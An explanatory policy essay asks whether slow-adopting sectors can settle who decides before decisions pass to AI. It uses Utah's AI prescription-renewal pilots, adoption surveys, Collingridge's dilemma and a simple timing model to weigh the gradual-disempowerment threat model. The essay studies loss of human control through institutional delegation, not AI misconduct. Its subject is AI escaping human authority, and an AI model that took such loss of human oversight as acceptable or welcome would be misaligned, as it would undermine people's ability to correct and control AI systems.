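# Can Slow-Adopting Institutions Set Rules for AI Before Decisions Are Handed Over? Government, Medicine, Law and Defense

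## What is the race between delegating decisions and governing them?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces people in many small steps. Writers on AI risk contrast it with an older scenario in which very capable systems seize control quickly. In the gradual version, a hospital buys a tool that handles routine requests, a benefits agency automates part of its caseload, and an army lets software rank targets. Each step looks reasonable to the people who take it, but the worry is that together the steps leave people with too little influence. Whether people stay in charge may depend on whether governments, hospitals, courts and armed forces settle who may decide what before they have handed over so much that it is too hard to take back.

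### Why institutions might stop needing people

The best-known version of the argument is a 2025 conference paper by Kulveit and colleagues, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It starts from the fact that institutions serve people partly because they need people to run. A state needs clerks, soldiers and taxpayers, and a company needs workers. People can bargain with an institution that needs them, or refuse to cooperate.

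AI threatens that dependence by offering a more competitive substitute for human labor and judgment in almost every function of society. An organization that keeps people where its rivals use machines pays more and moves more slowly, so competition rewards the replacement. Kulveit and colleagues claim that incremental gains in capability are enough to cause this, "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in everyday use of language models, takes from the same argument that people lose the means to steer societal systems as they become less central to running them. Regulation could in principle interrupt the process, and Kulveit and colleagues call for technical research and for governance aimed at this slow erosion of human influence. Their warning applies most if such governance comes late or not at all.

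This argument is a hypothesis about mechanisms that other scholars dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms in both this argument and a scenario by Kasirzadeh in which comparatively mild harms from AI accumulate.

A different group of skeptics doubts that decisions will be handed over before rules are in place. They argue that the most serious decisions, such as who gets a drug, who goes to prison and whom an army strikes, are made in sectors that adopt technology slowly, which leaves time to write rules. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm in high-consequence tasks, and they say of new uses in such tasks that "we can and must regulate them".

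### One prescription, three arrangements

When a patient with high blood pressure is about to run out of pills, somebody has to authorize the next 90 days' supply. A decision right is the recognized authority to make a given decision, and in the United States the right to renew a prescription normally belongs to doctors and a few other licensed practitioners. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state's regulators, explains that this is because each refill calls for a fresh look at doses, side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. A patient who keeps refilling without that review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

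AI can enter this decision at different depths:

- AI drafts the renewal. Software fills in the form, and the doctor reads the chart and decides.
- AI recommends the renewal and a doctor signs. The software has already questioned the patient and reached a view before the doctor looks.
- AI issues the renewal alone, and the pharmacy fills it.

Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision, or shape it so strongly that the person responsible rarely changes it. By this definition, a prescription renewal that AI issues alone is always delegated, while one that it only drafts usually isn't. When AI recommends a renewal and a doctor signs it, whether the decision is delegated depends on what the doctor does before signing, which the signature doesn't show.

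Utah has been running a version of this example since January 2026. The legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it the power to temporarily waive specific rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. The office made its first agreement on prescriptions with a company called Doctronic. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, reports that the test covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

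The agreement moves through the arrangements in order. The department explained in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that in Phase One a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In Phase Two, the AI issues the renewal and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In Phase Three, clinicians check only a random sample. The AI may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complex cases to a physician.

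Two later pilots follow the same pattern with different numbers. Legion, which also renews prescriptions, has to meet thresholds that the Utah Department of Commerce published. Nolla Health's app goes beyond renewals by selecting and issuing first-time prescriptions for acne, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The patient counts come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

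| Pilot | Doctor reviews before issue | Doctor reviews after issue | Doctor samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | Every renewal, for the first 250 patients | Soon after issue | Random sample |
| Legion, renewals | First 250 requests; over 98% agreement needed | Next 1,000 requests; over 99% agreement needed | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health, new and repeat acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% each month |

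Doctronic's early results show how hard it is to tell whether the AI or the physician has made the decision when a physician signs the AI's recommendation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest they asked for more information, and in most of those cases a second physician thought the request unnecessary. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, said doctors are in the loop, "but the AI is still doing all the work".

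Does 91% agreement mean that the doctors have delegated the decision? It could. It could also mean that the software is good and the doctors checked it with care. A careful reviewer of a reliable system and a careless reviewer of any system both produce high agreement, which is awkward, because agreement is also the number that Legion and Nolla Health must raise to earn lighter review. (Nolla needs 95%, and must also miss none of the cases that should have gone straight to a physician.)

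### Friction, spread and the cost of going back

Adoption is one person's or organization's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the spread of its use across a sector. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction and add that diffusion may require changes to organizations, norms and laws. A Utah patient who renews a prescription through Doctronic has adopted it. Diffusion would mean that AI renewals were common across American medicine. That is a long way off, though Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic had talked to regulators in Arizona.

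Institutional friction, meaning the approvals, liability, licensing, procurement, budgets and habits that slow an organization down, stands between adoption and diffusion. The law was the main obstacle to letting AI handle prescriptions. State and federal law technically bar AI programs from doing so, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signaled that it did not plan to intervene. But Holland & Knight points out that Utah gave up only its own administrative enforcement in its agreements with Nolla Health and two other companies. The companies still face federal law, and neither they nor their clinicians are shielded from liability.

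The harm from friction often falls on patients. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem of patients not taking their medicines to friction in getting the prescription. That is a vendor's figure and deserves some caution, but the same appointment that lets a doctor catch a dangerous drug interaction does leave some people without medicine. Anyone who relies on friction as a safeguard should expect steady and partly reasonable pressure to remove it.

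A governance response is the making and enforcement of rules on what AI may decide, whether by legislatures, regulators, courts, professional bodies or the organizations themselves. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is one example. It set out what the company's AI could do, but it also removed the friction by lifting the licensing rules that had stopped the AI from doing anything. The picture of a race is therefore slightly misleading, since the same office can permit delegation and govern it.

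Lock-in occurs when reversing a delegation would be so disruptive that institutions keep it even when they would not choose it again. The Doctronic pilot is far from lock-in. Physicians still approved every renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, so if Utah cancelled the program, patients could return to the doctors at their clinics. That could change if AI renewals spread for ten years. Dan Liljenquist, chief strategy officer of the hospital group Intermountain Health, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035 and regards AI as a bridge to a new model of care, as KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reported. If clinics came to rely on software for refills when deciding how many staff they need, switching it off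 would leave patients without medicine, and few officials would dare use their power to do so.

Lock-in of that kind is much less severe than the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause catastrophe, uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only when people have lost their influence over the direction of civilization and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Dependence and temporary delegation don't qualify. Lock-in in one sector is better understood as a step toward permanent disempowerment, and it matters mainly if many other sectors become locked in too.

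### What winning would look like

Institutions win the race over a given decision if an enforced rule on who decides is in place before the delegation becomes too hard to reverse. Dating the two events is a separate problem, but the rest of the definition already excludes many cases.

Even a strict rule about accuracy or data privacy does not settle who decides, and a rule does not count if nobody enforces it. On paper, Utah's rules provide fairly well for enforcement. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires monthly reports and, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, has "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot". About three months into the pilot, the office had received two of those reports and had not been told of any serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It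 did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Accounts also differ on an important part of the rule, how renewals are reviewed in Phase Two. The state told the licensing board that clinicians must review them soon after issue, while Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would sample 10% of cases.

People can win this race and still hand over some decisions, as long as they made that choice and could still make a different one. A legislature might look at the evidence and choose to let AI renew prescriptions for blood-pressure pills, just as it lets pharmacists give vaccines. Relying on a machine's judgment is not in itself a loss of power, and *Who's in Charge?* makes the same distinction about individuals who defer to a chatbot.

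### Three claims that come apart

Skeptics often reply that these institutions are slow, so people will stay in control. That reply combines at least three claims: that adoption is slow, that rules come before the delegation they govern, and that the rules keep real authority with people. Each can be true while the others are false, yet people often use evidence for one to support another.

Doctronic's nine months in Phase One support the claim that adoption is slow, since the company had strong reasons to move faster. Nolla Health's pilot, which opened on October 5, 2026, points the other way. It lets the AI send prescriptions on its own once a physician has reviewed the first 100 patients, a milestone that a popular app could reach quickly. In either case, slow adoption leaves time to set rules first only if rulemaking is faster. If a hospital system takes fifteen years to hand over a decision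 and the legislature needs twenty to regulate it, the handover still happens before the rules are in place.

Utah is a favorable case for the claim that rules come before decisions are handed over. The state's agreement with Doctronic was in place before the first patient used the service. However, the Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of it only after the system was live, and asked the state to suspend the program. The state declined, but later changed its methods. Nolla Health met the board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its prescription reviews. A newer refill pilot, by August AI, adds third-party evaluators and a formula for ranking the risk of different prescriptions, KPCW reported. The rules therefore improved while doctors were still approving every Doctronic renewal. It would be rash to generalize from this, because Utah has an office whose whole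 job is to write such agreements, and most decisions that AI might take over have no such office.

Formal authority is the right, on paper, to decide, and real authority is effective control over what is decided. Every Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it, the company's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times, according to HealthDay. In the pilot's last stage, a physician has to check only 10% of prescriptions, once a month. At that minimum, no doctor ever looks at the other 90%. The rule behind this arrangement came early and has an enforcer, but it transfers most of the real authority to the software, as its drafters intended. That may well be a good trade for mild acne. Still, it shows that a rule can arrive in time and not keep people in control of the decisions it covers.

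So the skeptics need all three claims to hold, at least for the decisions that matter most. Those who expect disempowerment must also show that failures will spread beyond one sector, reinforce one another and resist repair. Both sides have reason to watch cases where AI recommends a decision and a person signs it. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before they face it from autonomous agents. If that is right, much of the handover could happen while every official record still names a human as the decision-maker.

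## Why do government, medicine, law and defense adopt technology slowly?

The fullest argument that AI will be adopted slowly is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and argue that any general technology passes through four stages before it changes a society, each with its own speed limit. They don't claim that AI is weak or that progress will stall.

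The first stage is invention, when researchers develop a new method such as the large language model. The second is innovation, when companies turn the method into products. Adoption and diffusion follow. A sudden advance in invention doesn't produce equally sudden advances in the later stages. A hospital with a better model still has to work out who reads its output and what happens when that output is wrong.

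The stages also form a loop, because developers improve a product by watching it fail in use. When failures are harmless, the loop is fast. AlphaZero, a computer program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repetition, as more driving produced more data and better software, but that took over two decades because developers couldn't safely expand each round of testing very far beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI for other high-consequence decisions to improve in the same gradual way. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), their later reply to readers, adds that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design.

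### How strong is their evidence?

Part of the evidence for slow adoption comes from a study of predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict what will happen to people and making decisions about them on that basis. COMPAS, for example, predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) drew on 387 reports, articles and other items to list about 50 applications, including predictions of criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most used regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked variables. None used transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion in these areas lags decades behind innovation.

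The list is good evidence that sophisticated methods spread slowly, but much weaker evidence that institutions are slow to delegate decisions. Wang and colleagues write that predictive optimization has "proliferated widely", and they regard any use of it as illegitimate unless the developer can show how it avoids a set of recurring flaws. The age of the statistics hardly matters to the question of who decides, because a judge who always follows a simple formula has handed over as much of the decision as one who always follows a neural network.

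Their best-known example is a tool for spotting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built the tool into its software. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 27,697 patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the tool missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to a training variable that recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The model looked accurate in testing partly because its data included treatment decisions by doctors who already suspected sepsis.

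Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals are wary of complex models. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the first version of the tool was a penalized regression, which is one of the simpler methods. Hundreds of American hospitals were also already using the tool when Wong and colleagues published their results. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

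Epic released a second version in November 2022, which combines many decision trees and is trained on each hospital's own data. It scored higher, between 0.82 and 0.92 across four health systems, but still raised many false alarms. Hundreds of hospitals use this version too. Hospitals adopted a more complex method for a life-and-death task within a few years, probably because it came with software they had already bought.

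Their other evidence is how little people use AI. They cite a survey in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Because most users used it infrequently, it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the same survey team now puts the August 2024 figure at 45%, and the share had risen to 62% by May 2026.

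The share of work hours assisted by AI has also grown, from only 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (The survey changed its questions about time after August 2024, so earlier figures aren't comparable.) Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in the working paper that the Washington Center's article summarizes, found that weekly hours of use have stayed flat among people who use AI at work. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from new users.

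In their 2025 reply, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that deployment is different from diffusion. They note that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. They also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. That rise complicates their argument, because some of what looks like slow human adaptation may be the result of a badly placed menu, which a company can fix in one update.

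### Where the delay comes from

Approval before sale is often the slowest barrier. In the United States, a company generally has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before selling software for diagnosing patients, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Gathering the evidence for approval takes time, and a major change to the software can require more. Narayanan and Kapoor count these rules among the main safety limits on AI, although they acknowledge credible concerns that the rules have become too onerous.

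Liability slows adoption differently, by punishing mistakes after they happen. A doctor who accepts a machine's suggestion saves a few minutes, but if the suggestion is wrong, the patient can sue for malpractice. Lawyers likewise answer to clients and courts for what they file. Both have good reason to wait until colleagues have worked out how to use a tool carefully. But if most doctors come to rely on a tool and it works well, liability could instead encourage adoption, because a patient might sue a doctor who ignored it.

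Licensing limits who may practice medicine or law. Software holds no license, so a licensed person has to take responsibility, which is why Utah had to waive its rules before an AI could renew prescriptions. But licensing mainly stops AI from replacing the person who signs, and does little to stop that person from using a chatbot to decide what to sign.

In government and defense, much of the delay comes from procurement. An agency has to define what it needs, invite bids and sometimes deal with a legal protest from a losing bidder. Its security staff must then authorize the software before it handles official data, and classified networks require a separate authorization. Budgets add to the delay because the Pentagon begins planning its spending about two years before the money is available, and new programs generally can't start when Congress passes only stopgap funding. By the time a system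 arrives, the model inside it may be several generations old. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing have become obvious.

Rules on data slow down both users and developers. A clerk may be barred from pasting a patient's record into an outside service, and a hospital that can't share records with an AI company can't help it improve the product. Each organization may have to relearn what another has already learned.

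Finally, habit slows adoption. It weakens with practice, while an approval requirement stays until somebody changes the rule. Bick and colleagues asked nearly 14,000 American workers which of their main tasks they used AI for. The task explained only about 11% of the variation in who used AI, rising to 44% when they also accounted for differences between individual workers. Some people use AI for far more of their work than others who do the same job. Experience seems to be part of the reason, since workers who had used AI for at least six months applied it to about 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of an average of 4.7 tasks.

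Bick and colleagues indirectly measured how much these frictions matter in practice. They used a score of how much language models could speed up each task to predict how many workers would use AI for that task, then compared the prediction with what workers reported.

| Task | Workers using AI for it | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating patients' or clients' conditions or treatments | 4.2% | 17.9% |
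| Prescribing treatments or devices | 4.9% | 25.5% |
| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Ordering medical tests or procedures | 14.3% | 27.8% |
| Researching laws and precedents | 50.1% | 27.8% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that regulation, privacy and liability may explain the low medical figures. This is an interpretation, because their survey didn't cover workers' reasons for avoiding AI. Chance probably explains part of the result too, since these tasks were among those that fell furthest short of the prediction. Still, chance alone seems unlikely to explain why so many of the tasks that fell short were medical decisions with legal consequences.

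### Do the old lags still apply?

The best-known estimate of delay in medicine is that research takes 17 years to reach patients. Balas and Boren calculated this in 2000 by adding the average delays at successive steps, such as publication and entry into textbooks, and they estimated that only 14% of original research reached patients at all. When Morris, Wooding and Grant reviewed the literature in 2011, they found that studies had measured the delay between different start and end points. The figure is therefore rough evidence that delays in medicine can exceed a decade. It can't be used to predict when AI will be common in clinics, particularly because it describes research findings and not software.

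Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on the example of electricity. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and retrain their workers.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), objects to comparisons of this kind. She was answering a passage about personal computers, and argues that AI is closer to search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off in years. She also points out that surveys of adults miss the use of AI through business software. On her view, Narayanan and Kapoor could be entirely right about diffusion and still be wrong about AI, because slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". That is a fair criticism of the word "normal". It matters less here, since the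 institutions are exactly what is in question.

Recent figures for law fit her comparison better than theirs. Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* puts the share of people in legal occupations who use generative AI for work at 17% in the third quarter of 2024 and 67% in the last quarter of 2025. The share then fell to 53% by the second quarter of 2026. Swings that large suggest a small sample, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but they show adoption happening much faster than a 17-year wait.

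Medicine, by contrast, appears to be well behind in adopting AI. AI saved healthcare practitioners 1.5% of their work hours in late 2024 and 1.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* by Bick, Blandin and Deming. Time saved doesn't measure the number of users, but other surveys also show a large gap. In a Gallup poll from the third quarter of 2025, 21% of healthcare workers used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 50% in technology, according to Axios' *The jobs where people are using AI the most* (2025).

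Lawyers and doctors both need licenses and can be sued over their mistakes. One plausible reason they adopt technology at different speeds is that legal research produces text, which a lawyer can check before it affects the client. If so, the speed of adoption depends more on the task than on the sector, and a profession's slow average may hide fast change in some of its work.

Narayanan and Kapoor have softened their position in places. They now accept that AI adoption feels different because a new AI capability reaches everyone at once, whereas people had years to get used to the internet while prices fell. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

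### Friction on products and friction on people

Many of these barriers apply to products sold for a particular purpose. A company needs approval to market software for detecting tumors, but a general-purpose chatbot doesn't become a medical device just because a doctor asks it about a tumor. Similarly, procurement rules can delay an agency's contract for years without stopping an employee from opening a free account. *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (2024), a survey of 938 British professionals in education, health, social work and emergency services, calls this "bottom-up adoption". At the time, 45% of respondents already knew of generative AI being used around them.

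That may be why government doesn't look slow to adopt general tools. In late 2025, 43% of public-sector employees in the United States used AI at least a few times a year, compared with 41% in the private sector, according to Gallup figures in Semafor's *More employees are using AI, survey finds*.

Liability and professional codes, by contrast, apply to professionals whichever tool they use. This is the core of Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to claims that medicine is adopting AI recklessly. They point out that although the American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors use AI, this includes mundane work such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider asking for second opinions sensible, since even an unreliable system can help catch errors.

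The 4.9% figure for prescribing supports them, but Bick and colleagues warn that respondents report only the AI they notice, so their survey may miss tools that run inside other software. Epic's sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals this way. A doctor who would never ask ChatGPT what to prescribe may still respond to an alert from such a tool without thinking of it as AI.

### Resistance and uneven spread

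So far the frictions have been rules and routines that existed before AI. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people will also create new ones. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh, for considering only positive feedback, in which each loss of human influence makes the next more likely, and leaving out negative feedback, in which harm provokes a reaction that slows the process. For instance, job losses can lead to strikes, and the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. The workers AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812.

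Jedlička also objects that these scenarios assume a fairly uniform rollout. The European Union has stricter laws on AI, China has binding rules and tight political control, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. He therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and in different ways, which makes a "global and permanent" loss of influence less likely.

This correction is useful, but it gives only limited support to those who count on friction to slow AI adoption. Jedlička says the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. He also expects that people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a powerful bloc to defend it, and he includes lock-in among the mechanisms that shape a technology's path. Even if resistance slows the delegation of decisions to AI, dependence can make it hard to reverse.

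Uneven adoption also has mixed effects. A slow country can learn from a faster one's mistakes if its legislators pay attention. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument rests on competitive pressure, which comes from the gap between fast and slow adopters. A hospital in Lyon loses little if hospitals in Texas automate first, but an army that believes its rival's software picks targets faster has a much stronger reason to shorten its own approval process.

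## Why do rules tend to arrive late, and when is late too late?

Lawmaking is slow too, because a legislature has to agree on a text, an agency has to consult the public and draft the details, and somebody has to hire inspectors. Scholars of technology have given two reasons to expect rules to arrive after the technology they govern. Lawmakers don't know what to regulate until a technology is in use, and they work more slowly than engineers do.

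### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Utah's prescription pilot is still at the early stage. It is easy to cancel, but there is little evidence yet about its effects.

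A technology becomes harder to control as other technologies come to depend on it, because changing it means changing them as well. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Planners can make it worse by preparing for growth. In his example of a "hedging circle", energy planners who feared shortages built enough supply to meet generous forecasts, and consumers adjusted by using more, which seemed to prove the forecasts right. A hospital that hires fewer clinicians because it expects AI to take over refills could fall into a similar circle.

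He thought decision-makers should expect to make mistakes and choose options that they can correct quickly and cheaply, rather than try to forecast better. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice is wrong. He also favored keeping several technologies available and building systems from many small units. He studied projects including high-rise housing, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, and warned against long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialized infrastructure.

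For AI prescriptions, this advice might mean letting software renew them in only some clinics and keeping enough doctors to take the work back. The obvious objection is that this costs more, because small, reversible arrangements give up economies of scale and the hospital pays for both the software and the staff who could replace it. Collingridge saw that competition can stop people from considering alternatives, which is close to the mechanism that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

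Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology affects, or how to give them real influence when others hold more power. This matters for delegation because a decision that an agency can easily reverse may still be irreversible for the person it concerns. For example, an agency can switch off a faulty benefits system in a week, but a claimant may have lost her home by then.

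*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that experience refutes the most extreme form of the dilemma. Industrial democracies have greatly reduced pollution and limited the dangers of many new technologies, even though their regulators often acted late. Millions of dirty cars, for example, were on the road before anyone began cleaning them up.

The article attributes many of these successes to the harms being familiar. For example, chemists already know what a new engine's exhaust does. In aviation and nuclear power, the risks are harder to calculate, but a fairly small number of competent organizations run the systems and can build precautions into equipment and training. The article counts catching up as success only if the damage in the meantime is reversible.

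AI decisions fit this pattern only in part. Doctors already understand what a wrong dose does, so a state can measure errors and set limits on them. But *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists three kinds of risk that are especially hard to manage: those with newly identified causes, those that depend on how people and institutions respond to a technology, and those that come from broad, poorly defined capabilities. A gradual loss of human authority would depend heavily on how institutions respond to AI, whose capabilities are broad and poorly defined. Regulators could therefore learn to control AI's errors and still fail to notice that people are losing authority over decisions.

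### The pacing problem and its critics

The other reason rules arrive late is that technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) call this the pacing problem, and they collected work on it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. According to the publisher's description, science and technology have accelerated, and oversight has become "bogged down and slower".

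In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland explains how a rule, such as one on privacy, can be out of date when it arrives. Regulators write it around a snapshot of the technology, and by the time they finish, companies are doing something its wording doesn't cover. In the foreword, Peter French goes further, saying that if the lag increases, it will grow exponentially until law and ethics are irrelevant. He offers no measurements to support this, so it is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

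The pacing problem is different from Collingridge's dilemma, although people often mention them together. A faster legislature would reduce the pacing problem but still wouldn't know which harms to prevent, which is the knowledge problem in Collingridge's dilemma. Perfect foresight would solve that problem, but it wouldn't make legislators vote sooner.

Rules about who decides may go out of date more slowly than rules about technology. A requirement that a physician approve every prescription renewal applies equally to a 1990s formula and to next year's language model, while a rule that defines AI by its design may need rewriting every few years.

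Some writers think the lag does more good than harm. Law & Liberty's *Adaptation is the Key* calls it the "pacing benefit", because entrepreneurs can develop products without asking the government's permission first. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general law already covers most of the harms new technologies can cause. Courts can award damages for injuries, enforce contracts, punish fraud and require due process from the government, whatever tools the defendant used. He would rather let judges extend these principles case by case than have legislatures write special rules.

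This is a good answer for many harms. If a prescription renewed by AI injures a patient in Utah, the patient can still sue. But general law offers less guidance on who should decide. A patient who gets the right pills from software has lost nothing that a court would compensate, even though the decision has passed from a doctor to a machine. Due process is more relevant because it concerns how governments reach decisions, but somebody usually has to lose something and go to court before a judge can apply it to a new system. Judges also take time to develop the law, so their rules could still arrive after decisions have been handed over.

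Dickinson also argues that waiting lets regulators base rules on evidence instead of guesses. Regulators who act too soon end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". Law & Liberty gives the example of American regulators blocking a merger between the video rental chains Blockbuster and Hollywood Video while Netflix and YouTube were changing the industry.

Waiting produces evidence, but it also gives some people time to develop a stake in how that evidence is interpreted. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that when nobody knows how many fish can safely be caught, political pressure favors the more optimistic estimates, so fleets catch too many. Hospitals and software companies could put similar pressure on officials interpreting mixed results from an AI pilot.

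The critics' other main worry is that premature rules protect large companies. Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor of the major platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply. Dickinson adds that a bad rule can last a long time, because American agencies face so many procedural requirements that they avoid updating their rules.

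That last point partly supports the pacing problem, since it implies that rulemaking is slow. It also suggests that rules can become entrenched as technologies can, in which case Collingridge's remedy applies to both. Utah's temporary waivers are an attempt to apply it to rules, because the state can change the terms of a pilot without passing a new law.

These objections should probably count for less in the sectors considered here than they do for social media. Even *Adaptation is the Key* treats medicine and transportation as exceptions to permissionless innovation, because higher risks justify more regulation. A late rule on video rental does little harm, and people can often correct it afterwards. With AI decisions, it is hard to know how late a rule can be before the harm becomes serious or difficult to correct.

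### A simple timing model

A small illustrative model helps separate the factors that matter. It uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and doesn't forecast any real sector.

Suppose the share of organizations delegating a certain decision to AI follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few organizations are left to start delegating. The rate k sets how steep the curve is. Lawmakers begin work when the share reaches a, and they need D years to write a rule and put it into force. Lock-in begins at share L.

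The time margin is the date of lock-in minus the date when the enforced rule takes effect. A positive margin means that the rule came in time. To calculate it, the model uses the logit of each share, which is the natural logarithm of the share that has delegated divided by the share that hasn't. On a logistic curve the logit rises by k every year, so the years between a and L are the difference in their logits divided by k. Subtracting the time needed for the rule gives:

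Time margin = [logit(L) − logit(a)] / k − D

With a = 10%, L = 50% and D = 3 years, the logit of the starting share is about −2.2 and the logit of the lock-in share is 0, so the share of delegated decisions must rise 2.2 units before lock-in. If the share takes 10 years to rise from 10% to 90%, which is 4.4 units, k is 0.44 a year. Lawmakers then have a window of 5 years, and the margin is +2 years. If the same rise takes 3 years, the window shrinks to 1.5 years. Lawmakers still take 3 years, so the margin is −1.5 years and the rule arrives after lock-in.

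| Years from 10% to 90% | Rulemaking starts at | Lock-in at | Years to make the rule | Window | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 3 | 5.0 | +2.0 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 10% | 50% | 6 | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| 10 | 25% | 50% | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 3 | 3.1 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 1% | 50% | 3 | 3.1 | +0.1 |

The third row shows the fast case after friction has doubled the time needed for both adoption and rulemaking. The rule is now 3 years late instead of 1.5. Halving k doubles the window, and D has also doubled, so the margin doubles without changing sign. The same friction would turn the first row's margin of +2 into +4. Whatever values the other variables take, friction that lengthens adoption and rulemaking by the same factor never changes whether the rule arrives in time. It only increases the number of years by which the rule is early or late.

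The argument that slow institutions are safe because they are slow holds only if friction delays adoption more than it delays rulemaking. That may well be true in medicine, where a product needs approval before sale and the approving agency already exists. It is less likely where employees can open a chatbot in their browser but the legislature still has to create a regulator.

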